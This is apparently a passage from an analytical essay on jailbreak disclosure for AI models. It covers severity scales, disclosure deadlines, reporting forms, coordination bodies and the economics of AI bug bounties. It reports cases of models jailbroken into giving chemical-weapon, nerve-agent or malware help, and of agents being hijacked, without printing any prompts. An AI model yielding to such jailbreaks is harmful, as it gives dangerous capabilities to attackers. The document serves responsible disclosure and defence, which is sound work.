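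Google and OpenAI use rules designed for their reward programmes. Google grades abuse reports by impact and probability, which is closer to CVSS than to CJS, but its AI reward programme excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI's safety bounty relies partly on pass-or-fail conditions, such as a minimum success rate for prompt injections. Researchers can use such a threshold to decide whether to submit a report, but the company can't use it to rank the reports that pass.

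OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which had reached version 0.8 by July 2026, has a wider scope than CJS. It covers problems such as corrupted training data and misaligned agents as well as manipulation of a model through its prompts. Its developers have begun with the risks of AI agents, where CJS is weakest. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same jailbreak has very different consequences in a customer service chatbot and in a model that controls a company's servers, yet no CJS axis covers what the model is connected to. Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division and Anthropic all have representatives among the founding members of AIVSS, so the companies behind CJS are well placed to combine the two systems.

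CJS covers only cybersecurity. 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, has a partial equivalent for biology. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10, known as JEF, based on how many models and vendors a technique affects, how well it transfers between subjects, and how dangerous the resulting answers are. Unlike in CJS, a technique therefore scores higher if it works on several companies' models. The original tests covered two chemical subjects, the reproduction of a copyrighted book and political censorship. After a year of sorting real submissions, 0DIN expanded them to seven subjects, including anthrax, because attackers were using the same technique on one subject after another.

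The anthrax test checks whether an answer contains certain technical details and numerical values, and an answer must score at least 70% to qualify for submission to the bounty. This method is quick and consistent, but it doesn't measure how much the answer adds to a person's capabilities. An answer could pass by repeating information already available in a library, and instructions with the expected details might still fail in a laboratory.

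Adapting CJS to biology would require changing its capability axis as well as its examples. The axis gives most weight to output that helps experts, while much of the concern in biology is about novices. Anthropic's thresholds reflect concern about both groups. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A biological scale would need to give high scores for both kinds of help.

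The baseline would also be much harder to establish in biology. To check whether a jailbreak of Fable 5 offered anything new, Anthropic could test whether weaker models found the same software vulnerabilities. To do the same for a biological procedure, researchers would need a laboratory and volunteers, and they couldn't responsibly run the trial for the most dangerous procedures. They would have to rely on experts' opinions and safer substitute tasks, so any score for capability gain would be much less certain in biology than in cybersecurity.

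## When and to whom findings are disclosed

The hospital engineer in the opening example sent her jailbreak to the developer and agreed not to publish it yet. She still has to decide how long to wait, what to do if nobody answers, and whether to warn the makers of the two rival models that have the same flaw. Software researchers and vendors argued over such questions for decades before most accepted a compromise in which the finder reports privately and publishes after a fixed period. That compromise depends on the vendor being able to fix the flaw and on the fix reaching users, neither of which is certain with an AI model.

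### Publishing, waiting or keeping quiet

Immediate public disclosure means publishing a flaw without first giving the developer time to fix it. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer first and the public after an agreed or announced period. Non-disclosure means the details never become public, whether the finder tells the developer privately or nobody at all.

People who favor immediate publication assume that attackers already know of the flaw or soon will, so secrecy protects nobody for long. They also assume that people who hear of the flaw can protect themselves, for instance by switching off the affected program, and that vendors work faster when their customers are watching. For jailbreaks, the assumption about self-protection is the weakest. A company that has connected the model to its own servers can disconnect it, but someone who may receive a phishing email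 from a criminal with a jailbroken model gains nothing from knowing that the jailbreak exists. Nobody knows how soon attackers would find a given jailbreak by themselves, since the rediscovery rates that Herr and colleagues measured are for software.

Coordinated disclosure makes sense if the developer can fix the flaw before attackers find it independently. Some developers would do nothing while the finding stayed private, so the finder usually sets a date for publishing whether or not a fix is ready. Publication must also still be useful by then, and it usually is, because other developers can check their own products and customers can judge how the vendor behaved. Slides from a conference tutorial, *ACL 2025 Tutorial LLM Guardrails Security LLMSec* (2025), give the usual sequence for language models: notify the developer, allow a fixed time for a response (commonly 30 to 90 days), then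 release the details with credit to the researcher. The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a major outlet for research on language models, have required this since April 2025.

The argument for never disclosing a finding is that the details would help attackers more than defenders even after the developer has done all it can, and that few attackers would work them out on their own. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can plan attacks and troubleshoot weapons. A published technique could therefore reach very dangerous readers. But permanent silence keeps the technique from other developers with the same weakness, and a developer that knows a finding will never be published has less reason to act quickly. Barton-Cooper,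 who works at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, want policymakers, users and the public to be told that a jailbreak exists once it is safe to do so.

### Deadlines and patching in software

Software research supports the claim that publicity speeds up fixes. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerability reports. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch in the next short interval. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of patching each flaw on any given day, half of its flaws would still be open after 69 days. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 2.5%, half would have a patch within 28 days.

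Arora and colleagues also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster, and that open-source vendors were faster than others. Their result is good evidence that vendors respond to pressure, but it doesn't show that immediate publication leaves users safer. In the example, attackers would know about half of the flaws for about four weeks or more before a patch existed. A credible threat to publish might speed up patching by much of the same amount without exposing users in this way.

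Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, has relied on the threat of publication since 2014. It gives vendors 90 days to release a patch. If a vendor meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the patch. If not, it publishes at 90 days, though it may give a vendor that is about to finish up to two more weeks. The limit is seven days for flaws that attackers are already using.

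*A walk through Project Zero metrics* (Schoen, 2022) reports that vendors fixed 93.4% of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported to them under its deadline between 2019 and 2021. Fixes took 52 days on average in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. These figures have no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from better engineering or automatic updates. Project Zero also has Google's reputation and lawyers behind it, so a vendor may take the same deadline less seriously when a student sets it.

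Other groups allow less time. *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026) notes that a prominent open-source security mailing list allows at most 14 days of secrecy. Dahlman was discussing whether researchers who describe an unpublished flaw to a chatbot might leak it through the model's training data, and observed that training a large model takes much longer than 14 days. The same comparison matters for jailbreak reports, because a developer can add or adjust a classifier in two weeks but can't train a new model.

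### Why the software deadline fits models badly

Researchers can normally publish the details of a software vulnerability once a patch is out. A jailbreak may never have a patch in that sense. According to the ACL tutorial, whether an attack prompt works depends on what the attacker asks for, so the same technique can fail on hate speech and succeed on something else. A developer that retests only the reporter's example could therefore close the case too early. Researchers who want to publish after a fix need to agree with the developer beforehand on what counts as one, for example a maximum success rate on a set of requests that the developer hasn't seen.

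A deadline is reasonable for blocking a known technique, which a developer can often do quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that some methods stop a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Making a model resistant to techniques nobody has reported is a research problem with no end date, so a deadline for it is pointless.

Disclosure is harder to time when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. If the engineer tells only one developer, which blocks her jailbreak after ten days, and she publishes the next day, she exposes two rivals that had no warning. If she tells all three, publication has to wait for the slowest, unless she sets one date for all of them. The two systemic jailbreaks in CERT's April 2025 note raised this problem on a large scale. Cyber Security News' *New Inception Jailbreak Attack Bypasses ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, & Copilot* names Anthropic,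 Meta and the French developer Mistral among the companies affected.

Delaying disclosure achieves less with an open-weight model, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Some hardware flaws are similar. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026) reported in June that researchers at a company called Paradigm Shift had published an exploit for a flaw in the chips of some iPhones, which no software update can remove. Waiting could not protect the owners of those phones, but publication could let them know that they needed a newer device. Publishing a jailbreak of an open-weight model similarly helps companies that run the model for customers, since they can put their own classifiers in front of it, but it doesn't protect the potential victims of someone who runs a private copy. A short private warning would help the main hosting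 companies, and a finder should probably give one even when the developer can do little.

For some jailbreaks, one sentence explaining the idea gives a reader most of what they need to reproduce the attack. By contrast, an attacker who reads a software advisory naming the faulty component and its severity score may still need days of skilled work to build an exploit. CERT's April 2025 note outlined two jailbreak techniques in general terms, and news sites repeated the outlines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that researchers should keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but be free to describe their work at a high level after a fix or a waiting period. This is sensible for complicated attacks, but a high-level description of a simple attack may be nearly the same text as the attack. In that case, the researcher can safely publish only which models it affected, how often it worked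 and how long the developer took to respond.

### Transluce's policy and the AEF-1 standard

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to turn these differences into rules. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. It must also give malicious actors a meaningful advantage that could soon lead to concrete harm, and a specific technical fix must exist. Traditional computer security holes generally qualify, and so do a small minority of safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks and those that unlock dangerous biological or offensive hacking abilities.

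Transluce generally tells the developer about these findings first. If the system is already public, Transluce generally publishes within 60 days, though it may agree to wait longer for a developer that is making an honest effort. It may also warn companies that host the affected model and other developers whose models could have the same flaw. The engineer's jailbreak would probably belong in this category, because it produces attack code that older models can't write and the developer can train a classifier against it.

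Transluce decides case by case whether to give developers advance notice of behavioural flaws, which include sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), manipulation, hate speech and harm to users' mental health. It considers whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager benefits from knowing at once that one product responds badly to talk of self-harm, and that information is of little use to an attacker. Advance notice would mainly give the company time to prepare its public response. Treating behavioural flaws separately is therefore well founded, although some of Transluce's examples are borderline. Its behavioural list includes grooming minors and producing extremist material, and malicious people could use a reliable way of making a model do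 either.

A universal jailbreak of an open-weight model may have no feasible fix. It would then seem to fall outside the definition of a security vulnerability, which requires that a fix exist, even though the lack of a fix makes it more dangerous. An exception covers this case by allowing Transluce to withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially about systems that nobody can patch. Transluce may also withhold some attack prompts so that it can later check whether a developer fixed the general problem or only blocked the published examples.

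Another exception lets Transluce skip notifying developers that have no reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour, or that have a record of retaliating against researchers. This gives developers a reason to adopt such policies and not to retaliate. It may also leave the public exposed for longer if the developer would have fixed the flaw when told, so the exception seems better suited to sycophancy than to a jailbreak that provides help with weapons. Binding agreements override the policy, including the secrecy terms that developers sometimes attach to special access for evaluators. Evaluators may therefore be less free to publish findings about the systems they have examined most closely.

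Transluce wrote the policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find during this work, so developers know in advance how an evaluator will treat them. A hobbyist has no such obligation and may never have thought about disclosure before finding something.

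### From report to reply

AI has no equivalent of Project Zero's table showing how long vendors take to fix reported flaws. The few recorded timelines vary greatly and come mostly from researchers who complained or coordinators who kept notes, so they are a poor guide to the typical case.

The Zero Day Initiative (2023), which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors, told OpenAI on 5 December 2023 about a way to bypass ChatGPT's restrictions on describing people and things in pictures. In the quickest reply described here, OpenAI said the same day that its bug bounty did not cover this type of problem. The initiative published an advisory and gave the flaw a CVSS score of 6.5, which it reached by rating the effect on confidentiality as high.

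A year later, a coordinator had more success. According to Cullen's CERT note on a ChatGPT jailbreak found by Dave Kuszmar, CERT notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024. By 30 January 2025, the note listed the problem as mitigated and included a statement from OpenAI thanking the reporter. The 45 days between those dates match CERT's standard waiting period before publication. This may be a coincidence, but the waiting period is meant to get vendors to act before CERT publishes.

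In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now called SpaceXAI, at the email address listed for model problems in the company's bounty rules. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the only reply was automatic. They made the episode public ten months later without describing the technique.

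Legal scholars warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting the risks of their models because a plaintiff could later use the record to prove negligence. A company that never acknowledges a report has less to explain in court. This incentive is real, but reports can also go unanswered because too few staff handle them, so a single unanswered email doesn't reveal the cause. In Gleave's experience at FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, developers listen to the organisation but dispute its severity ratings, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act on any particular finding.

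A jailbreak that a company has marked as resolved may still work. A researcher who worked with CERT found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Anthropic's Claude, according to iGuRu's *Anthropic* (2026), a report on a Greek technology site. Anthropic marked both as resolved. Shortly before the company's stock market listing, the researcher used the same prompts to retry one of them, Inception, which was one of the two techniques in CERT's April 2025 note. The researcher says that it worked and that Anthropic had not answered further reports. The report gives only the researcher's side. Anthropic may have blocked the technique in one model and released another without the protection, or may have fixed it only for the most dangerous subjects. In either case, the company and the researcher understood "resolved" differently, and without a public definition no outsider could tell who was right.

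### Pliny the Liberator and the withheld jailbreak

A jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator became known for publishing jailbreaks immediately. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Pliny announced on X within about a day that the models would now discuss subjects including a nerve agent and malware. Dataconomy's *new openai models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) notes that OpenAI had opened a $500,000 challenge for people to report new risks in the same models, and that Pliny went public instead. OpenAI couldn't have fixed the copies already in circulation, so a private report would have achieved less than usual. It could still have helped OpenAI with its next models and given hosting companies time to prepare.

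In July 2026 Pliny announced a jailbreak that supposedly worked on all major models, but withheld the method. If the claim was correct, publishing the method would have let attackers use it against all of those models before any developer could respond. That is a strong reason to withhold it from the public, but not from the developers, who could have begun work on classifiers the same day.

Whether it is responsible to announce a flaw without technical details depends on who receives those details. Since July 2025 Project Zero has announced many of its reports within about a week of sending them to the vendor, naming the vendor, the product and the deadline but giving no technical information. Customers learn that a problem exists, and the vendor already has what it needs to fix it. If the finder makes the same kind of announcement but tells the developers nothing, attackers learn that a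 search is worth their time while the developers don't know what to fix.

The public can't check a claim that a jailbreak works on "all major models" if the method is unpublished. The jailbreak might work on every dangerous subject or only on mildly forbidden ones, and might succeed every time or once in fifty attempts. A finder who doesn't trust the companies could demonstrate the technique to a coordinator or a government institute, which could then confirm the claim without publishing the method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give reasons why a capable finder might hesitate to use the official routes, including the confidentiality terms that come with some bounties. Those terms are a fair objection to joining a bounty programme, but they don't apply to someone who sends an unsolicited report and asks for nothing in return.

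### What a reporter has to fill in

Many people who would prefer to report privately don't know where to do so. Longpre and colleagues studied 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, government agencies, vulnerability coordinators and operators of incident databases. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people at AI developers and 14 academics. Many of the AI researchers they consulted were unaware of the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even more were unaware of coordinators such as CERT.

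The forms differ greatly in length and in what they let the reporter do. Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure, and eight provide for coordination with other organisations. The table below shows some of them, along with FLARE-AI, the form Longpre and colleagues built. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

| System | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Total fields |
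|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (on Bugcrowd) | No | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic (on HackerOne) | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google (AI reward programme) | No | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | 7 | 19 |
| CERT | Yes | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA | No | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS | No | 15 | 53 |
| FLARE-AI | Yes | 6 | 17–30 |

Someone who has found a flaw in three companies' models may have to complete several reporting forms, with overlapping questions in different words. Reporters told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted short forms, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. Developers need to know the model's version and mode, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product. Most forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to a free text box. Recipients also said they need to know whether the reporter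 has already published the flaw or is about to, because this can make a report urgent. Only the forms from CERT and Google include that question.

The reporting channels inside products are worse for this purpose. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's, which offer two options. Users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement and can't track the complaint. They can also fill in a form for reporting unlawful content, with a warning that Google may take no action. Both options are attached to a particular answer, so a researcher can't explain the method that produced it. Google's staff may therefore never learn that the same method produces many other harmful answers.

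Anthropic's disclosure rules for jailbreaks depend on the subject. Its programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is open to anyone, lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, and explicitly allows them to report the same technique to other developers. Its biology programme admits selected participants and is much more restrictive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast to external pressure after the Fable 5 suspension rather than to the risk itself. They are probably right about the timing of the cyber programme, but the risks do differ. Defenders can often repair software that a jailbreak helps someone attack, but they have no equivalent fix for most people's vulnerability to a pathogen. That difference justifies keeping biological prompts and answers secret for longer, but not stopping a researcher from warning a second developer.

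### One form for several recipients

FLARE-AI is meant to remove the duplicate work, and it requires only six answers. The engineer would first answer three sorting questions, about harm, bad intent and illegal material. Her answers determine which later questions appear, so a person reporting a biased hiring tool doesn't have to describe an attacker. She would then select the affected products, and the software would show her the relevant usage policies and suggest recipients.

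The reporting system doesn't store reports on a server or require the researcher's name, so she can download her finished report without sending it to anyone. If she chooses to send it, the system uses direct connections and official email addresses to deliver it to the recipients she selects from dozens of developers, agencies, databases and coordinators. The report is in a structured, machine-readable format, so when she tags a model, the system can add its developer and the relevant coordinators and databases to the proposed list of recipients.

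This solves the clerical problem well. It also makes mistakes more serious, because a single click can send an unfixed jailbreak to many organisations, any of which could leak it. Incident databases exist to make information public, so a reporter who wants a waiting period should wait until it ends before sending them the report. Longpre and colleagues themselves warn that centralised information about flaws could attract attackers, which is one reason not to store reports.

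Security researchers tried early versions of the form with real flaws, and the team corrected the problems that came up, which is some evidence that the form is usable. The team has not yet measured whether developers fix flaws faster as a result, and a developer can still ignore a well-structured report as easily as an email. CERT, MITRE and Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, worked with the team on sending out the reports, and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on the design.

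### Who coordinates a shared flaw

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* calls for coordination centres for flaws that may affect many developers. A centre would identify every affected company, persuade each to respond and choose a disclosure date that is fair to all, tasks that now fall to the person who finds the flaw.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT) has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. It contacts the affected vendors, helps to arrange fixes and publishes an advisory, so no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely. It operates under the US Department of Homeland Security and CISA, which gives its emails more weight than a stranger's. Its April 2025 note shows that the same procedure can get companies to respond on the record about jailbreaks. CERT can't force them to fix anything, as DeepSeek's reply and the later complaint about Claude both suggest.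 For the engineer with three affected models, the best option is probably to send the same report to all three developers and to CERT on the same day, with one publication date. She has been able to send it to CERT through FLARE-AI since July 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement that lets members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about vulnerabilities privately. This could be faster than going through a public coordinator, because engineers who build similar classifiers can exchange examples directly. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, but sharing inside the forum might leave no public trace. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore ask the members to publish how much they use the agreement. However much they use it, the agreement would not help developers outside the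 forum. Researchers outside the member companies also cannot confirm that the company they warned passed the warning on.

A US executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a clearinghouse, a central body that collects findings and distributes them. Two months later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for an independent clearinghouse to handle jailbreaks of all developers' models. It would accept reports all year, grade them on a common scale, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would help researchers publish after a limited waiting period, and would release figures on how many jailbreaks it received and how long each company took to fix them. Those figures would be the first real equivalent of Project Zero's, and might put more pressure on slow companies than any single report.

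Under the proposal, developers would pay for the rewards, so it would need rules to keep them from influencing the grades. A clearinghouse would also hold a collection of working attacks on the most capable models, which would require stronger security than most organisations have. If a government runs it, researchers may fear that intelligence agencies will keep a useful jailbreak secret for their own use. The United States created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether the government should disclose software vulnerabilities or keep them secret, and researchers would want to know whether a comparable rule applied to jailbreaks before they submitted anything valuable.

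## What a finding pays: bounties and other buyers

In a bug bounty, a company lists the flaws it wants to hear about, researchers look for them at their own expense, and the company pays whoever first reports a valid one, however long it took to find. Piao and colleagues found that 40% of the 264 AI vendors they studied ran a bounty, while another 16% accepted reports under published rules but paid nothing. Only 33 of the vendors with bounties published what they paid for AI flaws. Programmes that pay for jailbreaks are rarer still, and most admit only selected researchers, who must keep their findings secret.

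### From submission to payment

Anthropic runs a bounty on HackerOne for ordinary security flaws. Under its May 2026 rules, the program covers the company's infrastructure and code. It pays nothing for jailbreaks, harmful content or hallucinations, though Anthropic gives an email address for reporting them. Participants must register their test accounts under a HackerOne address and label their traffic so that the company can tell them from attackers. People who are on US sanctions lists or live in a country under US sanctions can't take part.

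The researcher then has to prove the flaw with a working demonstration and steps that someone else can follow. The demonstration must go no further than necessary. For example, someone who finds a way into a customer database should not download the data to prove that the flaw is real.

Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, after which its staff try to reproduce the problem. If two people report the same flaw, only the first reproducible report earns money, and several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause earn a single award. In May, Anthropic was reworking how Claude Code, its programming tool, asks permission before running commands. It warned that it would probably close reports of ways to bypass this step as duplicates if the new design would fix them. A researcher could therefore find a real flaw that nobody else had reported and still earn nothing.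 A report that leads only to a change in the documentation earns $100, if Anthropic chooses to pay.

Researchers must hand over the details before they know what the company will pay, and they may not demand payment for disclosing them. Without the second rule, a bounty would be hard to distinguish from extortion, but together these rules give the company nearly all the bargaining power. The economist Kenneth Arrow described the general problem in 1962: buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. A company that wants more reports has a reason to pay fairly, but only if researchers can find out how it treated others.

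The last condition is confidentiality. In the security bounty, researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report similar flaws to other companies at any time. The company's standing programme for jailbreaks is much stricter. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need express permission to reveal any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed.

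### Security bounties and safety bounties

The largest sums are for software flaws. When OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023, the top award was $20,000. It rose to $100,000 in March 2025 (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*) and to $172,000 in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Few researchers will get near that figure, because a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT normally earns up to $30,000, and only an "exceptional" one earns up to $100,000. Bonuses for a high-quality report and for past contributions make up the rest. The change to ordinary awards may matter more, since the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.

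None of that money goes to someone who gets ChatGPT to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. If developers pay for such findings, they do so through separate safety programmes with smaller budgets and narrower rules. The table lists the main safety programmes, with OpenAI's security bounty for comparison.

| Programme | Announced | What it pays for | Top award | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
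| Anthropic, trial of new safeguards | August 2024 | Universal jailbreaks | $15,000 | Selected researchers |
| Anthropic, trial of new classifiers | May 2025 | Universal jailbreaks | $25,000 | Selected researchers |
| Anthropic, standing programme | Ongoing | Universal jailbreaks in biology | $35,000 | Selected researchers |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | July 2026 | Cyber jailbreaks | No sum announced | Anyone |
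| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 biology | April 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in biology | $25,000 | Selected researchers |
| OpenAI, ongoing biology programme | July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in biology | $50,000 | Selected researchers |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | March 2026 | Mainly hijacked or misbehaving agents | $7,500 | Anyone |
| Google, AI reward programme | October 2025 | Attacks on AI products, but not jailbreaks | $20,000 | Anyone |
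| OpenAI, security bounty | November 2026 (latest increase) | Software vulnerabilities | $172,000 | Anyone |

Anthropic first offered $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025 it offered $25,000 for breaking an updated set of classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The standing programme now pays up to $35,000, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Participants receive a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a copy of the newest model with its live classifiers. Free access is worth a good deal to someone who may need thousands of attempts. Anthropic alone decides whether an answer contains enough harmful information to qualify.

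Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* describes a form that people outside the programme can use to report universal jailbreaks in biology, but it promises no reward. For cybersecurity, Anthropic invited all researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne when it published its draft severity scale. The hospital engineer from the opening example could report hers there if it worked on Fable 5, but she couldn't tell from the announcement whether she would earn $100 or $10,000.

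OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. The bounty covered the model only in Codex Desktop, the company's programming application. Anyone who succeeded later, even with an entirely different prompt, was not entitled to a reward.

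On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) replaced this contest with an ongoing private programme and doubled the award to $50,000. The higher award also applied to GPT-5.5 until 27 July, when testing of that model ended and only GPT-5.6 remained eligible. The programme still covers only biology, although the universal jailbreaks AISI kept finding in GPT-5.6 before its release were for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty pays at most $7,500 and excludes general jailbreaks, according to Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. It pays for ways to hijack agents, extract proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and evade account bans or controls on automated use. Some of these findings help protect the company more directly than the public.

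Google pays its maximum of $20,000 for the most serious kind of attack on one of its most important products. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026, reports that Google pays most for attacks that make an assistant take harmful actions or leak a user's private data, and more for a flaw in Google Search than for the same flaw in NotebookLM, a research tool. It argues that Google should also pay for jailbreaks that release dangerous information.

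Across vendors more widely, bounties for AI flaws are not clearly lower than those for other vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues found that 20 of the 33 bounty programs with public prices used the same price list for both. The other 13 priced AI flaws separately. Nine of these paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None of the nine paid more for an AI flaw than for the worst ordinary flaw. But these prices mostly apply to problems that vendors accept as security flaws, and few vendors accept jailbreaks.

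### What researchers have actually earned

OpenAI's security bounty has the longest public record. The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* reported that the program had paid 50 rewards by mid-June 2023, about two months after launch, at an average of $786. The total was about $39,300, or less than $9 for each person who had signed up. The program had paid 209 rewards by March 2025 and 417 a year later, when Quinn reported an average of $590.95 for the latest three months.

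OpenAI paid about as many rewards in the year after it raised the maximum to $100,000 as in the two years before. The higher maximum may have attracted more researchers, but OpenAI also released many new products that year, with new bugs to find. The average reward was lower than in 2023 even though the maximum was five times as high, so the maximum is a poor guide to what a researcher can expect to earn.

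Awards from the Safety Bug Bounty have been smaller. Within days of the launch it had paid two, averaging $500. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that by June the total was six, and the average over the previous three months was $250, the programme's minimum. The paper dates the programme's start to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it, so the count may include a private trial. Either way, OpenAI had probably paid no more than a few thousand dollars in total.

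The critique offers three possible explanations. Its author thinks the most likely is that OpenAI's products are already robust. The other two are that too few people know about the programme and that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejected or why. The rule that an attack on an agent must work at least half the time probably also keeps the number down.

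Outsiders know even less about payments for universal jailbreaks, apart from the prizes in Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025. The private programmes' results are covered by secrecy terms, so researchers deciding whether to apply can't find out how often anyone wins. OpenAI's secrecy agreement for the GPT-5.5 contest covered all prompts, findings and communications, so a winner probably couldn't have announced the award without permission.

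### The expected pay of a jailbreak hunter

A researcher can still roughly estimate the expected hourly pay by multiplying the award by the chance of finding a qualifying jailbreak and the chance that the company accepts it, then dividing by the hours of work. Suppose the award is $50,000, the researcher has a 2% chance of finding a qualifying jailbreak, the company accepts 80% of such findings, and the search takes 200 hours. The expected payment is $50,000 × 0.02 × 0.8 = $800, or $4 an hour.

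The 2% is an assumption, but not an unusually pessimistic one, since Anthropic's 2025 challenge had about one winning team for every 85 participants. The $4 an hour is an average. The researcher in this example has a 1.6% chance of earning $50,000 and a 98.4% chance of earning nothing. To have an even chance of being paid at least once, they would need to make 43 such searches, or more than four years of full-time work.

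The best searchers can expect much more. Someone with a 50% chance of success in 20 hours could expect $1,000 an hour from the same award. AISI's experts, who have privileged access, may be among them. A $50,000 bounty is thus a very good offer for a few specialists but a poor one for everyone else. It works well if the company already knows who the specialists are, but badly if the next important finding will come from someone who has never tried this before.

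Raising the top award is an expensive way to change that. OpenAI would have to offer $500,000 to bring the first researcher's expected pay from $4 to $40 an hour. Partial awards cost less. If the researcher also had a 10% chance of earning $5,000 for answering some of the questions, expected pay would rise to $6.50 an hour, and the company would pay an average of $500 more per researcher. OpenAI and Anthropic allow smaller payments only at their discretion, so researchers can't count on them.

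The same researcher could look for ordinary software bugs instead. At the $591 average that Quinn reported, finding one valid bug every 20 hours would earn them about $30 an hour, and the income would be much more regular.

### Other rewards, and what researchers complain about

People accept these odds for reasons other than money. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), Akgul and colleagues asked 56 software bug hunters what mattered to them, had 159 people rate the answers, and interviewed 24. Rewards and the chance to learn were the most important benefits. Reputation was among the least important, which is surprising given the effort bounty platforms put into public rankings.

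Kahn reports that Gray Swan invites the best participants in its public contests to join paid testing for its clients. For a beginner, this may be worth more than the prizes, since $300,000 split equally among the 15,000 members of its chat channel would be $20 each. Early access to a model can also be a reward. The Future of Life Institute notes that in December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for such access, without announcing any payment.

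Academics' careers depend on publications, so a programme that forbids them to publish takes away most of what they would gain from taking part. An assistant professor might reasonably refuse to spend 200 hours on a 2% chance of $50,000 if that time would otherwise produce a paper.

The worst problems Akgul and colleagues found were in communication, especially companies that didn't respond and disputes over reports. Other studies that Piao and colleagues reviewed found the same frustrations with slow replies, arguments about severity and little feedback. AI vendors may be improving. Of the policies that mention AI, 65% commit the vendor to a timetable or standard of service, compared with 31% of the others. However, vendors that mention AI also tend to have more developed policies in general, and they may not keep these commitments.

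### How the supply of findings responds to price

If researchers care about many things besides money, higher rewards may produce few extra reports. Sridhar and Ng (2021) tested this in *Hacking for good* using HackerOne data, and estimated a price elasticity of supply between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median programme. At that elasticity, a 10% increase in rewards brings only 1% to 2% more valid reports, and doubling rewards brings 7% to 15% more. On those figures, a company with little money can run a useful bounty, but even a rich one can't make its products safe just by raising rewards.

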